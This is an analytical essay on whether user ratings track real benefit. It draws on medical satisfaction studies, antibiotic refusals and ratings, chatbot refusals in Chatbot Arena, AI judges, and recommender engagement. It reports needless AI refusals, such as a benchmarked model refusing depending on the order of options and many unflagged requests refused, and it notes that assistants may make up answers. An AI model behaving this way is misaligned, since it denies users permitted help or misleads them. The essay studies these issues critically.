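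That reply would work if the researchers had measured health directly, but at the stage where the link appeared, they relied on patients' own descriptions of their health, and some people give generous answers to every question. For example, of two men with equally bad hearts, one might call his health very good and give his doctors 10 out of 10, while the other calls his health fair and gives them a 7. The adjustment compares the cheerful man with less cheerful people who also call their health very good, and those people probably have better hearts than he does. He is therefore more likely to die than they are, and the analysis links his higher risk to his satisfaction. In the table, some of the 800 satisfied patients "in good health" would actually be unhealthy.

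Some of the study's other figures fit this explanation. Among patients who described their health similarly, each additional chronic disease was associated with 3% higher odds of being in the most satisfied quarter, and each hospital stay with 7% higher odds, although emergency visits were associated with lower odds. The final stage of adjustment does not solve the problem, because it still adjusts for patients' own descriptions of their health. Adjusting for diagnoses and hospital stays without also adjusting for those descriptions would help, but none of the three stages does this.

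*Healthcare Experiences Are Associated with Colorectal Cancer Mortality* (Ochoa-Dominguez, Pickering and colleagues, 2023) followed 5,135 older Americans with colorectal cancer. It adjusted for the recorded stage of their cancer and for their other diseases, but not for self-rated health. Patients who reported better experiences did not die at a significantly higher rate. The only significant link was that Black patients who found it easier to get the care they needed died at a slightly lower rate. This would be expected if patients rating their own health generously had produced the earlier result, but the study covers only one disease and describes previous cancer research with mixed findings.

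The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. In Jerant and colleagues' final model, the odds ratio was 1.59 for being in the most satisfied quarter and 1.79 for smoking. It is hard to believe that being satisfied with your doctor raises the risk of death nearly as much as smoking does, even though the comparison is rough because the model adjusts for some of the harm smoking does to health.

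Jerant and colleagues also considered whether doctors give more attention to patients close to death. They thought this unlikely, because the most satisfied patients reported better health than other patients did. But only 1.1% of the most satisfied patients died during the study, so the average health of the whole group is weak evidence about the health of those who died.

The link with death appeared only in women. This could easily be a chance result, because the researchers had not predicted it and had also looked for differences by age, race, education, income, self-rated health and period. They rightly present it as tentative.

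Even before the adjustment for health, the most satisfied patients did not clearly live longer, so these studies give little support to the idea that satisfying care benefits patients. But I would not conclude from them that it is dangerous.

### What a patient's own rating follows

Whether someone dies depends on much besides their medical care, so it's useful to compare patients' overall ratings with the care itself. *Patients' global ratings of their health care* (Chang, Hays and colleagues, 2006) did this for 236 people aged 65 or older who were at risk of declining health. The researchers used 207 measures of whether a patient had received the recommended care for conditions such as pneumonia and heart disease, and took most of the data from medical records.

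RAND (2006), a research organization that took part in the study, reported that patients rated their care 9 out of 10 on average but received only 55% of recommended care. This gap proves less than it seems to, because nobody told the patients that a 9 should mean 90% of recommended treatments, and a 9 might mean "better than my last doctor". More importantly, patients gave significantly higher ratings when their doctors communicated better, but not when they received better technical care.

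The study included only 236 patients, all from two health plans. A sample of that size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.1 about two times in three, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. But it is good evidence against a strong one, which would be needed to judge a person's treatment from that person's rating.

Hays also co-wrote this study, so he was not claiming that ratings measure everything. He thinks patients are the best source of information about communication, courtesy and access to care, and that surveys complement technical measures. Someone can agree with him and still think a high rating is weak evidence that the patient got the right drug.

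### A natural experiment with ambulances

Researchers can also test satisfaction scores by checking whether patients are more likely to survive at hospitals with higher average scores. But the sickest patients may seek out the best hospitals, which would make those hospitals look worse than they are. Ideally, researchers would assign patients to hospitals at random.

*Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2019) uses ambulance assignment as a natural experiment, a situation in which events assign people to groups almost as a researcher would. Many parts of the US have more than one ambulance company, and which one answers an emergency call often depends on whose turn it is or who is free. The companies tend to take patients to different hospitals. In New York, according to a study the paper cites, patients who lived in the same postal code as a public hospital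 went there 64% of the time in a fire department ambulance but only 29% of the time in a private nonprofit one. Two neighbors with the same illness can therefore end up in different hospitals largely by luck.

The study covered 546,700 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, who went to the hospital by ambulance with conditions such as strokes and broken hips. For each patient, the economists calculated the average patient-experience score of the hospitals where the ambulance company took its other patients. Then they compared patients from the same postal code who rode with different companies.

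Suppose one company usually takes patients to hospitals that score 10 points higher than another company's, where the average score is 67. Companies do not always use their usual hospitals, so the first company's patients end up in hospitals that score only about 6 points higher. The study's estimates imply that about 1.7 percentage points fewer of these patients die within a year. The economists divide 1.7 by 0.6 to estimate the effect of a full 10-point difference, which gives 2.8 percentage points.

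| Outcome | All patients | Change with a score 10 points higher | 95% interval (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted within 30 days | 15.0% | −2.1 points | −3.5 to −0.7 |
| Died within 30 days | 17.0% | −0.6 points | −2.1 to +1.0 |
| Died within one year | 37.2% | −2.8 points | −5.0 to −0.6 |

The effect on deaths within a year is large but uncertain. For deaths within 30 days, the data are compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no effect or a small harm.

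The method only works if the ambulance company is unrelated to the patient's chances except through the choice of hospital. Patients were similar in age, sex and most illnesses whichever company came, but companies that favored higher-scoring hospitals carried slightly fewer Black patients (by 1.2 percentage points) and drove nearly a mile farther, on journeys that averaged 7 miles. The economists adjusted for these differences. They also ran an ordinary comparison that didn't use the ambulances, and found a reduction in one-year deaths of only 0.6 points. We would expect this smaller figure if sicker patients tended to go to higher-scoring hospitals, hiding most of the benefit.

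This evidence doesn't show that satisfaction itself saves lives. A well-run hospital may have nurses who explain medicines properly and also notice when a patient is getting worse. Both would benefit patients, but it is the explanations that patients would reward with higher scores. If a hospital raised its score by repainting the corridors, there would be no reason to expect fewer deaths.

### Comparing raters and comparing providers

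Fenton and Jerant asked whether patients who give high scores live longer than patients who give low ones. Doyle and colleagues compared hospitals, using scores from earlier patients rather than from the patients whose outcomes they studied.

This removes the problem of the cheerful man with the bad heart, whose 10 out of 10 reflects his temperament more than his doctors' care. When a hospital averages the answers of several hundred patients, differences in temperament largely cancel out, and the result depends more on the hospital they shared. The official scores are also adjusted for patients' age, education and self-reported health, in case one hospital treats more people who tend to give low ratings.

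The two kinds of comparison can even point in opposite directions in the same data. Here are two invented hospitals:

| | Satisfied patients | Dissatisfied patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Hospital | 80 of 800 died (10.0%) | 16 of 200 died (8.0%) | 96 of 1,000 died (9.6%) |
| South Hospital | 70 of 500 died (14.0%) | 55 of 500 died (11.0%) | 125 of 1,000 died (12.5%) |
| Both | 150 of 1,300 died (11.5%) | 71 of 700 died (10.1%) | 221 of 2,000 died (11.1%) |

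Satisfied patients die more often than dissatisfied ones, both within each hospital and when the two hospitals are combined. But North has more satisfied patients and fewer deaths than the other hospital, so it is the better choice for a patient. A researcher who compared only individual patients would think satisfaction is a bad sign.

The real studies might also disagree for simpler reasons. Doyle and colleagues studied older people in emergencies, more than a third of whom died within a year, while the other two studies covered adults of all ages and a year of mostly routine care. They also used different surveys. The table shows only that both findings can be true.

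More recent studies have also mostly found that better hospitals get better scores, but their evidence is weaker than the ambulance study's. In *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared patient scores with the safety grades that the Leapfrog Group, a rating organization, gave 1,390 US hospitals. The average overall rating fell from 3.3 out of 5 at hospitals with an A to 2.8 at those with a C and 1.6 at the seven with an F. The researchers did not adjust for how ill the patients were, and they caution that hospital averages cannot show whether the patients who reported better experiences received safer care.

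Kang and colleagues also found that scores for doctors' communication were higher at safer hospitals, but after adjustment for the other patient scores, higher communication scores went with lower odds of an A. The sign of a single result can flip when scores overlap this much, because the calculation can't cleanly separate them. Kang and colleagues don't believe that good communication makes hospitals dangerous.

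Addo, Mykletun and Olsen (2026), in *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective*, reviewed 220 hospital studies and found mostly positive relationships between patients' experiences and their outcomes. But they counted satisfaction itself as an outcome, so some of the studies only show that patients with good experiences were satisfied. Most of the studies (144) also took their measurements at a single point in time. Addo and colleagues call for more long-term research connecting what patients report with objective outcomes.

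The relationship also doesn't hold everywhere. In Ghana, *Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities* found that clients' opinions of their clinics correlated slightly negatively with technical quality (−0.10), whereas the staff's opinions correlated positively (0.46). Clients may have been judging things that the technical measures left out, but their opinions would not have helped anyone find the clinics with the best technical care.

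The choice of survey questions may matter as well. *Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia* compared mental health providers' survey scores with an audit of their care. The audit results had a statistically significant correlation of 0.33 with patients' ratings of their own outcomes, and a correlation of 0.21 with their satisfaction, which was not significant. As with the preventable deaths, this doesn't establish a real difference between the two correlations, but it is a reason to ask people whether they got better as well as whether they were satisfied.

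### What carries over to AI

The warning about comparing raters applies to AI assistants with almost no change. Suppose a developer reports that people who gave its assistant five stars were less lonely or better off six months later than people who gave it two. This would be weak evidence that the assistant helped them, because people whose lives are going well may rate everything generously. If the five-star raters were worse off instead, that would be equally weak evidence of harm, because people in serious trouble may be the most grateful for any help.

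Developers can avoid this problem by comparing versions of an assistant. This is easier for them than for hospitals because they can assign users to versions at random, rather than rely on ambulances to distribute people by chance. They can then see which group fares better, whatever ratings individual users gave.

The version of an assistant with the higher average score is much less certain to be the better one than the ambulance study might suggest. In a hospital, good communication and good treatment partly depend on the same things, such as having enough nurses, and explaining a drug properly is itself part of the treatment. But two versions of an assistant may differ in little except tone. Scores are more likely to be informative when the assistants being compared differ in many ways, including competence.

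The hospital scores also come from a more careful survey than most AI ratings do. *Patient experience with hospital care following the Maryland global budget revenue model* explains that US hospitals survey a random sample of patients between 48 hours and six weeks after they go home. Most of the questions are about specific parts of their care, such as how often the nurses communicated well, and patients answer on a scale from "never" to "always". A thumbs-up usually comes from a user who chose to rate the reply within moments of getting it, and it may refer to any aspect of the reply. Developers could copy the hospitals' method, but until they do, the hospital results give little support for relying on thumbs ratings.

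Even with a better survey, an evaluator choosing between two versions has a harder task than the economists, who had data from many hospitals. Even if higher-scoring hospitals generally have fewer deaths, the higher-scoring hospital will be the worse one in many pairs. A developer could check whether the past releases that users rated higher also left them better off. With only ten releases the answer would be rough, but it would be about the developer's own assistant.

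That check requires information about outcomes, which is medicine's greatest advantage over AI evaluation. Official records include a patient's death whether or not the patient answered a survey, but no such record exists of people who followed a chatbot's advice about a lease and lost their deposit. Even the medical studies followed only the patients, so they could not have detected harm to anyone else.

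## Ratings when the right answer is no

Antibiotics don't help a cold, which is caused by a virus, so a good doctor refuses when a patient with a cold asks for them. Refusing spares the patient side effects and protects other people, because bacteria that survive one person's treatment can spread and are then harder to treat. In the simple model of a rating, an unnecessary antibiotic can please the patient (p) while harming both the patient's later health (h) and other people (e). If patients mark doctors down for refusing, the doctor with the better rating may be the one who behaves worse. Likewise, a chatbot that declines harmful requests could get lower ratings than one that complies.

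### What withholding an antibiotic costs a doctor

Kambam and colleagues analyzed 47,695 video visits that adult patients of a US telemedicine practice had rated. All the patients had bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection such as a cold, and the researchers left out anyone with another diagnosis that might have justified an antibiotic.

| Prescription | Visits | Five stars | One star |
|---|---|---|---|
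| Antibiotic | 7,074 | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Another drug only | 29,654 | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| None | 10,967 | 92.4% | 2.4% |

After adjustment for the diagnosis, the patient's age and other differences, the odds of five stars were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription. About 92% of visits without a prescription got five stars, so this odds ratio implies about 97% with an antibiotic, a difference of only five percentage points. The average rating was 4.97 with an antibiotic and 4.83 with no prescription, and Kambam and colleagues question whether the differences are meaningful.

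They may still matter to doctors. At these rates, a doctor who prescribed nothing to 1,000 such patients would get about 24 one-star ratings, while a doctor who gave them all antibiotics would get one or two. In surveys the paper cites, clinicians say worry about poor ratings contributes to overprescribing.

The averages probably also understate how strongly disappointed patients react, since the data don't identify which patients wanted an antibiotic. If only one patient in four did, and those patients account for the whole 5.3-point gap in five-star ratings, the share of them giving five stars would have fallen by about 21 points.

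Some of the drop in ratings seems to come from getting no drug at all. The other drugs were mostly for symptoms, such as cough medicines and nasal sprays, and patients who got one gave five stars often enough to close more than half of the gap.

Kathryn Martinez and colleagues found larger differences in an earlier study, published in 2018. It covered 8,437 visits with 85 doctors on a telemedicine platform where, according to a summary from the medical publisher NEJM, 66% of visits ended with an antibiotic. The rate was 15% at the practice that Kambam and colleagues studied. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are physicians overprescribing antibiotics to get higher ratings from patients?* reports that, in Martinez's study, 72% of patients who got no prescription gave five stars, compared with 86% of those who got a drug other than an antibiotic. That gap of 14 points compares with 3 in the later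 study.

### Refused requests and frugal doctors

In *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction* (2018), Jerant, Fenton and colleagues studied patients' actual requests at 1,319 visits. This let them distinguish refusals from visits where the doctor prescribed nothing and the patient hadn't asked for anything. When doctors denied a referral, a pain drug, another new drug or a lab test, satisfaction was about 9 to 20 percentile points lower. A 20-point drop would move a visit from the 50th percentile of satisfaction to the 30th.

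Denying antibiotics made no clear difference to ratings, which seems to contradict the telemedicine studies. The sample may have included too few of these denials to show an effect, or patients may take a refusal better in person than from a stranger on a screen. For the other requests, the dissatisfaction may have come before the denial, since someone already unhappy with a doctor may ask for a referral to a different one.

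Even if individual refusals lower a doctor's ratings, doctors whose patients get less unnecessary care don't seem to have worse ratings overall. In *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, Sanghavi and colleagues examined the patients of 100,743 US primary care clinicians. They used insurance claims to estimate how often each clinician's patients received any of eight services that seldom help, such as scans for new back pain and prostate tests for men of 75 or older, and sorted the clinicians into ten groups by that estimate. Patients in the group with the least low-value care rated their health care 9.16 out of 10, and patients in the group with the most rated it 9.13. The only sizable difference was in punctuality, where clinicians in the group with the most low-value care did worse.

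In the study, researchers counted tests in one large random sample of patients and took ratings from a separate survey, only 1.5% as large, with almost no overlap. If an anxious patient asks for every test and also rates her doctor generously, her tests count toward the doctor's total, but other patients supply the ratings, so her temperament is unlikely to affect both figures. Patients who like tests may still choose doctors who order them, and separate samples don't correct for that.

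These results are good news for doctors, but they don't show that refusals have no effect on ratings. A frugal doctor may seldom have to refuse anyone, and the primary care clinician appeared on fewer than half of the claims for low-value services. The effect could also be too diluted to detect. If a doctor refuses one patient in 20, and each of those patients gives a rating one point lower, the doctor's average falls by only 0.05 points. Apart from waiting times, the largest difference that Sanghavi and colleagues found between any two groups was 0.058 points.

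So a doctor who refuses when necessary can probably keep a good average, at least where refusals are rare. The risk is greater when an evaluator compares two versions of an assistant whose average ratings differ by a few hundredths of a point, because a difference in how often they refuse could determine which one scores higher.

### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's paired responses let researchers compare a refusal with an answer to the same request. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 such pairs. He labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was right 88% of the time on answers held back for testing. The classifier separates ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as declining to give today's gold price because the model has no access to it.

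Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals tied 41% of the time, presumably in part because both models sometimes refused. When compared with a normal answer, an ethical refusal won only 4% of the time. Developers who want to rank high in the Arena therefore have a reason to make their models refuse less.

The same person judged both answers, so differences in temperament between users can't explain this result. But seeing another model do what the first one declined to do may make the refusal look unusually bad, and most people who get a refusal have no second answer to compare it with.

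Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied how people respond when a chatbot refuses a request. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this natural experiment to compare how often users sent another message after each kind of reply, which measures engagement rather than satisfaction. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group that he could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

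Comparisons that ignore what users asked can exaggerate how much refusals drive them away. With Koala-13b, an early open model, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the difference shrank to 3 points once Kireyev controlled for their requests. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. Continuing isn't always a good sign. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the messages that people typed after a refusal repeated the refused request or pushed it further.

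An evaluator with enough ratings could use the same method to measure how much a refusal reduces thumbs-up ratings, but that measurement would not show whether the refusal was right.

### How AI judges score the same refusals

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had two language models judge the Arena pairs in place of users. Ethical refusals won 31% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama 3 70B did, compared with 8% when users judged.

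Those figures overstate the disagreement, because the AI judges declared far fewer ties, which gave every kind of answer more chances to win. Leaving out the ties makes the comparison fairer:

| Share of decided comparisons won | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answers | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusals | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The judges agree closely with users about normal answers and fairly closely about technical refusals. They favor ethical refusals much more often than users do, but these refusals still lose more often than they win. Pasch suggests that because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, the models favor refusals when they judge other models' answers. That is plausible, but he did not test it, and newer judges may behave differently.

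He also declines to say whether the users or the judges are right. The win rates can't show which, because they count sensible and silly refusals together. A judge that gave credit for any reply mentioning harm would look more ethical than the users, but it would also reward a lot of useless caution. Switching from user ratings to an AI judge may therefore replace a bias against refusing with a bias toward it.

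### Justified and needless refusals

Some refusals deserve a low rating. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a sure option and a gamble in made-up situations. On a task about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The order of the options doesn't affect whether a request is harmful, so a user who gave one of those refusals a thumbs-down would be giving the developer accurate information.

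Needless refusals may have been common in the Arena too. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks for things like hate, violence and crime. The filter left 70% of the ethically refused requests unflagged, and these often involved jokes or cheating at video games. It surely misses some harmful requests, and would probably miss the landlord's request for an advertisement that left out the damp. Still, many users with unflagged requests had good reason to be annoyed by a refusal.

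Users' votes differ only slightly between the two kinds of refusal, so they aren't a good guide to both. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when the filter had flagged the request and 7% when it hadn't. Even refusals of flagged requests lost about four times as often as they won.

An invented example shows how this affects an average. Three versions of an assistant each receive 1,000 requests and should refuse 50 of them. Users approve of 80% of answers and 20% of refusals, whether or not the refusal is justified.

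| | 50 harmful requests | 950 harmless requests | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Answers all | Answers all | 80% |
| Version B | Refuses all | Answers all | 77% |
| Version C | Answers all | Refuses 50 | 77% |

Version A has the highest score, although it helps with every harmful request. Version B does exactly what it should, but it scores the same as version C, which gets every difficult case wrong. The developer could improve C by removing its needless refusals, which would raise its approval to 80%. The same increase in B's score would mean that it had started helping with harmful requests.

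Someone other than the user has to sort the refusals into justified and needless ones, preferably before seeing the ratings, so that low ratings count against the system only where the refusal was needless. The reviewer also needs to look for harmful requests that the assistant answered, since these won't appear in a list of refusals and users may have rated the answers highly.

Asking users directly whether a reply was ethical may not help much. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that how the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's judgments of whether its reply was ethically appropriate, while the intent behind the request accounted for 0.04%. People seem to have judged the reply by how much help it gave and largely ignored the intent, even though the same help can be fine to give one person and dangerous to give another.

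Refusing for technical reasons can also be justified when the alternative is making something up. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, though they liked genuine answers best. An assistant that makes up answers may therefore please people more than one that admits it can't answer.

### Whether a better manner repairs the loss

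A refusal may lower satisfaction scores less if the doctor or chatbot handles it well. Kambam and colleagues studied a practice that trained its clinicians, partly through role-play, to explain why an antibiotic wasn't needed. They prescribed antibiotics for upper respiratory infections at a rate almost 75% below published telehealth rates, and for bronchitis at about half the published rate. Yet the practice's ratings were higher than those in earlier studies of practices without such programs.

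This is encouraging, but the study did not randomly assign clinicians to the training. It was also more recent than Martinez's and covered only two conditions, for which patients may not have expected a prescription. And the training did not remove the gap between visits with and without antibiotics.

Taking more time may help too. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) reports that in telemedicine visits for children, longer visits got higher ratings only when the doctor did not prescribe an antibiotic. Each additional six seconds raised the odds of five stars by 3%, which compounds to about a third over a full minute. Among the adults in Kambam's study, an additional minute raised the odds by only 3%, and the effect was similar whatever the doctor prescribed. Pediatricians in the children's study prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors and still got five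 stars more often, so some doctors can refuse without being disliked for it.

Chatbots often refuse without much tact. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 70% of models' refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason, with little apology or hedging. An ethical reason tends to blame the person asking, which may be why ethical refusals did worse than technical ones in the Arena. Ethical refusals there won more often when they were longer or stayed closer to the user's topic. Explanations also raised satisfaction with refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, but people who received explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who received no refusals.

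OpenAI has tried to change what the model offers as well as how it says no. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method the company used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend, but intent is easy to disguise. OpenAI's older model o3 gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound at a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but flatly refused when asked for the same details more bluntly. GPT-5 withheld the details from the engineering version, but pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

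During training, each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. (This h is unrelated to the hidden effects in the earlier model.) The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to offer the alternatives. If the developers added the scores instead, the dangerous instructions would get 1 and the flat refusal 1.1, and a slightly less helpful refusal would do no better than the instructions. Multiplication prevents helpfulness from making up for a completely unsafe answer, but a satisfaction score has no such safeguard.

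Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use. One of their comparisons used two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, about as safe on plainly malicious ones, and more helpful when its answers were safe.

A reasoning model did much of the grading, and human reviewers provided a further check. Pasch found that AI judges rated ethical refusals much higher than users did, so users may also rate a checklist lower than the grader did. But people in *Let Them Down Easy!* reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial help, which suggests that safe completions would recover at least some of the lost satisfaction.

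How much an alternative can improve the rating of a refusal depends on the request. After refusing, a doctor can still offer a patient with a cold something for the cough, and a chatbot can still explain firework regulations. Someone who wants to forge a supervisor's signature may accept help with writing to the supervisor instead, but any acceptable reply will dissatisfy a user who wants only the forgery. Politeness can also raise the ratings of unjustified refusals. If a developer rewrites an assistant's refusals in a kinder tone and the score goes up, the assistant may still be turning away the same people for no good reason.

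## What recommender systems show about clicks, ratings and welfare

A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person. The companies that run the big ones have years of data on what users click, and many also survey users about what they saw. Researchers have also measured whether people feel better after their feed changes or after they leave the platform. Such evidence is still scarce for AI assistants, so the recommender results are useful to know before trusting either clicks or ratings.

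### Why platforms began asking users

Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, which keeps people on the platform longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. But people also engage with things they dislike. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that as posts get close to breaking Facebook's rules, people engage with them more "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collect such evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, along with what staff from seven large platforms said at a workshop. One internal Facebook analysis found that users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it was among those that reached the most people.

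Short tests can mislead a company even about engagement. For a random group of users, Facebook once removed some of the ranking rules that held back clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month these users were more active than everyone else, but after two years they were less active.

Many platforms therefore show users a short question about a random sample of posts, such as "Is this post worth your time?" With clicks and feedback buttons, a small group of very active users often supplies most of the data, and random sampling avoids this problem. There are far too few answers to rank every post, so the platform trains a model to predict how each user would answer and ranks posts partly by those predictions. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys. One of them reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers,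 which is about as weak as the match between AI judges' estimates of satisfaction and users' real scores.

Even loose predictions of survey answers can be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with users staying long term, although Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

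Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Platforms got noticeably different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", presumably because the second question asks people to think about others. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. That may have been sensible, but it means a company can pick a question for the answers it tends to produce. Anyone who relies on a developer's survey should ask which other questions the developer tried.

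### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform can produce feeds people regret using even when the company running it only wants them to be happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

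In their model each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to one post at a time, and if a post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform at all, but during a visit it can only leave when a post fails to grip the impulsive self. Four quantities determine what happens:

- u is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
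- w is what the same time would be worth if the user spent it elsewhere.
- s is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested.
- m is the "moreishness" of the content, the chance that a post carries the impulsive self on to the next one.

On average, the reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − s) posts. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another m + m² + m³ + ... posts, which adds up to m/(1 − m). The user gets nothing from these extra posts and loses w on each. With some letters changed, the paper's equations for an average visit are:

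Posts viewed = 1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m)

Benefit = (u − w)/(1 − s) − wm/(1 − m)

Suppose a post is worth 2, the same time elsewhere is worth 1, and s is 0.8. The reflective self then stays interested for five posts and gains 1 from each. Here is what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else:

| Moreishness (m) | Posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
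| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off by 4, so the reflective self stays away. A platform that tracks only the middle column sees steady improvement until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

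The platform could also have got its users to view eight posts by making the content interesting for longer. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.875, with no moreishness, gives an average visit of eight posts and a benefit of 8 instead of 2. Visit length is the same in both cases, so no one can tell from it which kind of change the platform made.

Gripping content can sometimes be good for people. If posts became more valuable as they became more moreish, so that u = 2 + 0.8m, the benefit would rise from 5 to a peak of 6 at m = 0.5, then fall. A chatbot that ends its replies with a suggested next question could be on either side of that peak.

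The model assumes that the reflective self is right about what the person really wants. Someone could object that an evening of silly videos is a good evening and that regretting it the next day is puritanical. If we accept the assumption, though, a survey helps only when the reflective self answers it. A thumbs-up in the middle of a long session may come from the impulsive self, in which case it adds little to what the clicks already showed.

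In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 6,488 participants that compared a system recommending what people actually tend to choose with one recommending what they would ideally choose. Recommendations that matched people's ideals got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and were more likely to say that their time had been well spent. A company that chose between the systems by clicks would have picked the one that was worse by users' own account. Feeling better off is still self-reported, however, and doesn't prove that people learned more or slept better.

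### What Twitter's ranking gave people

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement on Twitter (now X) with users' stated wishes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

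The results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers vary. A difference of 0.1 would move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Users want tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Users want tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author is hostile to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
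| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterward | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments found that ranking tweets by engagement made people spend more time on the platform. But users only slightly preferred the tweets this ranking showed them, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it.

A newer study suggests that the mismatch comes from how the algorithm ranks posts rather than from whom people follow. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to match their own values (a correlation of 0.30). Among posts from those accounts, however, the algorithm tended to promote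 ones that expressed values the user didn't share (a correlation of −0.15). In a replication, the mismatch held for Democrats, but Republicans showed a very slight match.

Epstein and colleagues found that likes and reposts fitted users' values fairly well but replies did not, probably because people often reply to argue. They analyzed only 961 likes, reposts and replies, and they say the explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

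One remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each user wanted most out of the roughly 20 that user had judged. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those selected by the engagement ranking, and they contained less hostility between political groups.

But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. The selection included fewer tweets written by people on that side, and it did not detectably improve what readers thought of their opponents. Readers apparently minded being insulted much more than insults to other people. In terms of the simple model of a rating, asking a better question brought the score closer to the user's own benefit but still left out the effects on others.

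The researchers found a partial solution. Users could only answer yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. In the first simulation, the computer broke ties at random. When it broke them in favor of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell a lot, and readers no longer saw a larger share of tweets from their own side. This did not lower users' scores for the tweets they saw, because the computer only swapped tweets they had scored equally. Similarly, when users rate two versions of an assistant about the same, an evaluator can choose the one that treats other people better.

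The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, and nobody used the resulting feed. With a bigger pool, readers might have welcomed civil posts from the other side.

### Feeds that are better for other people

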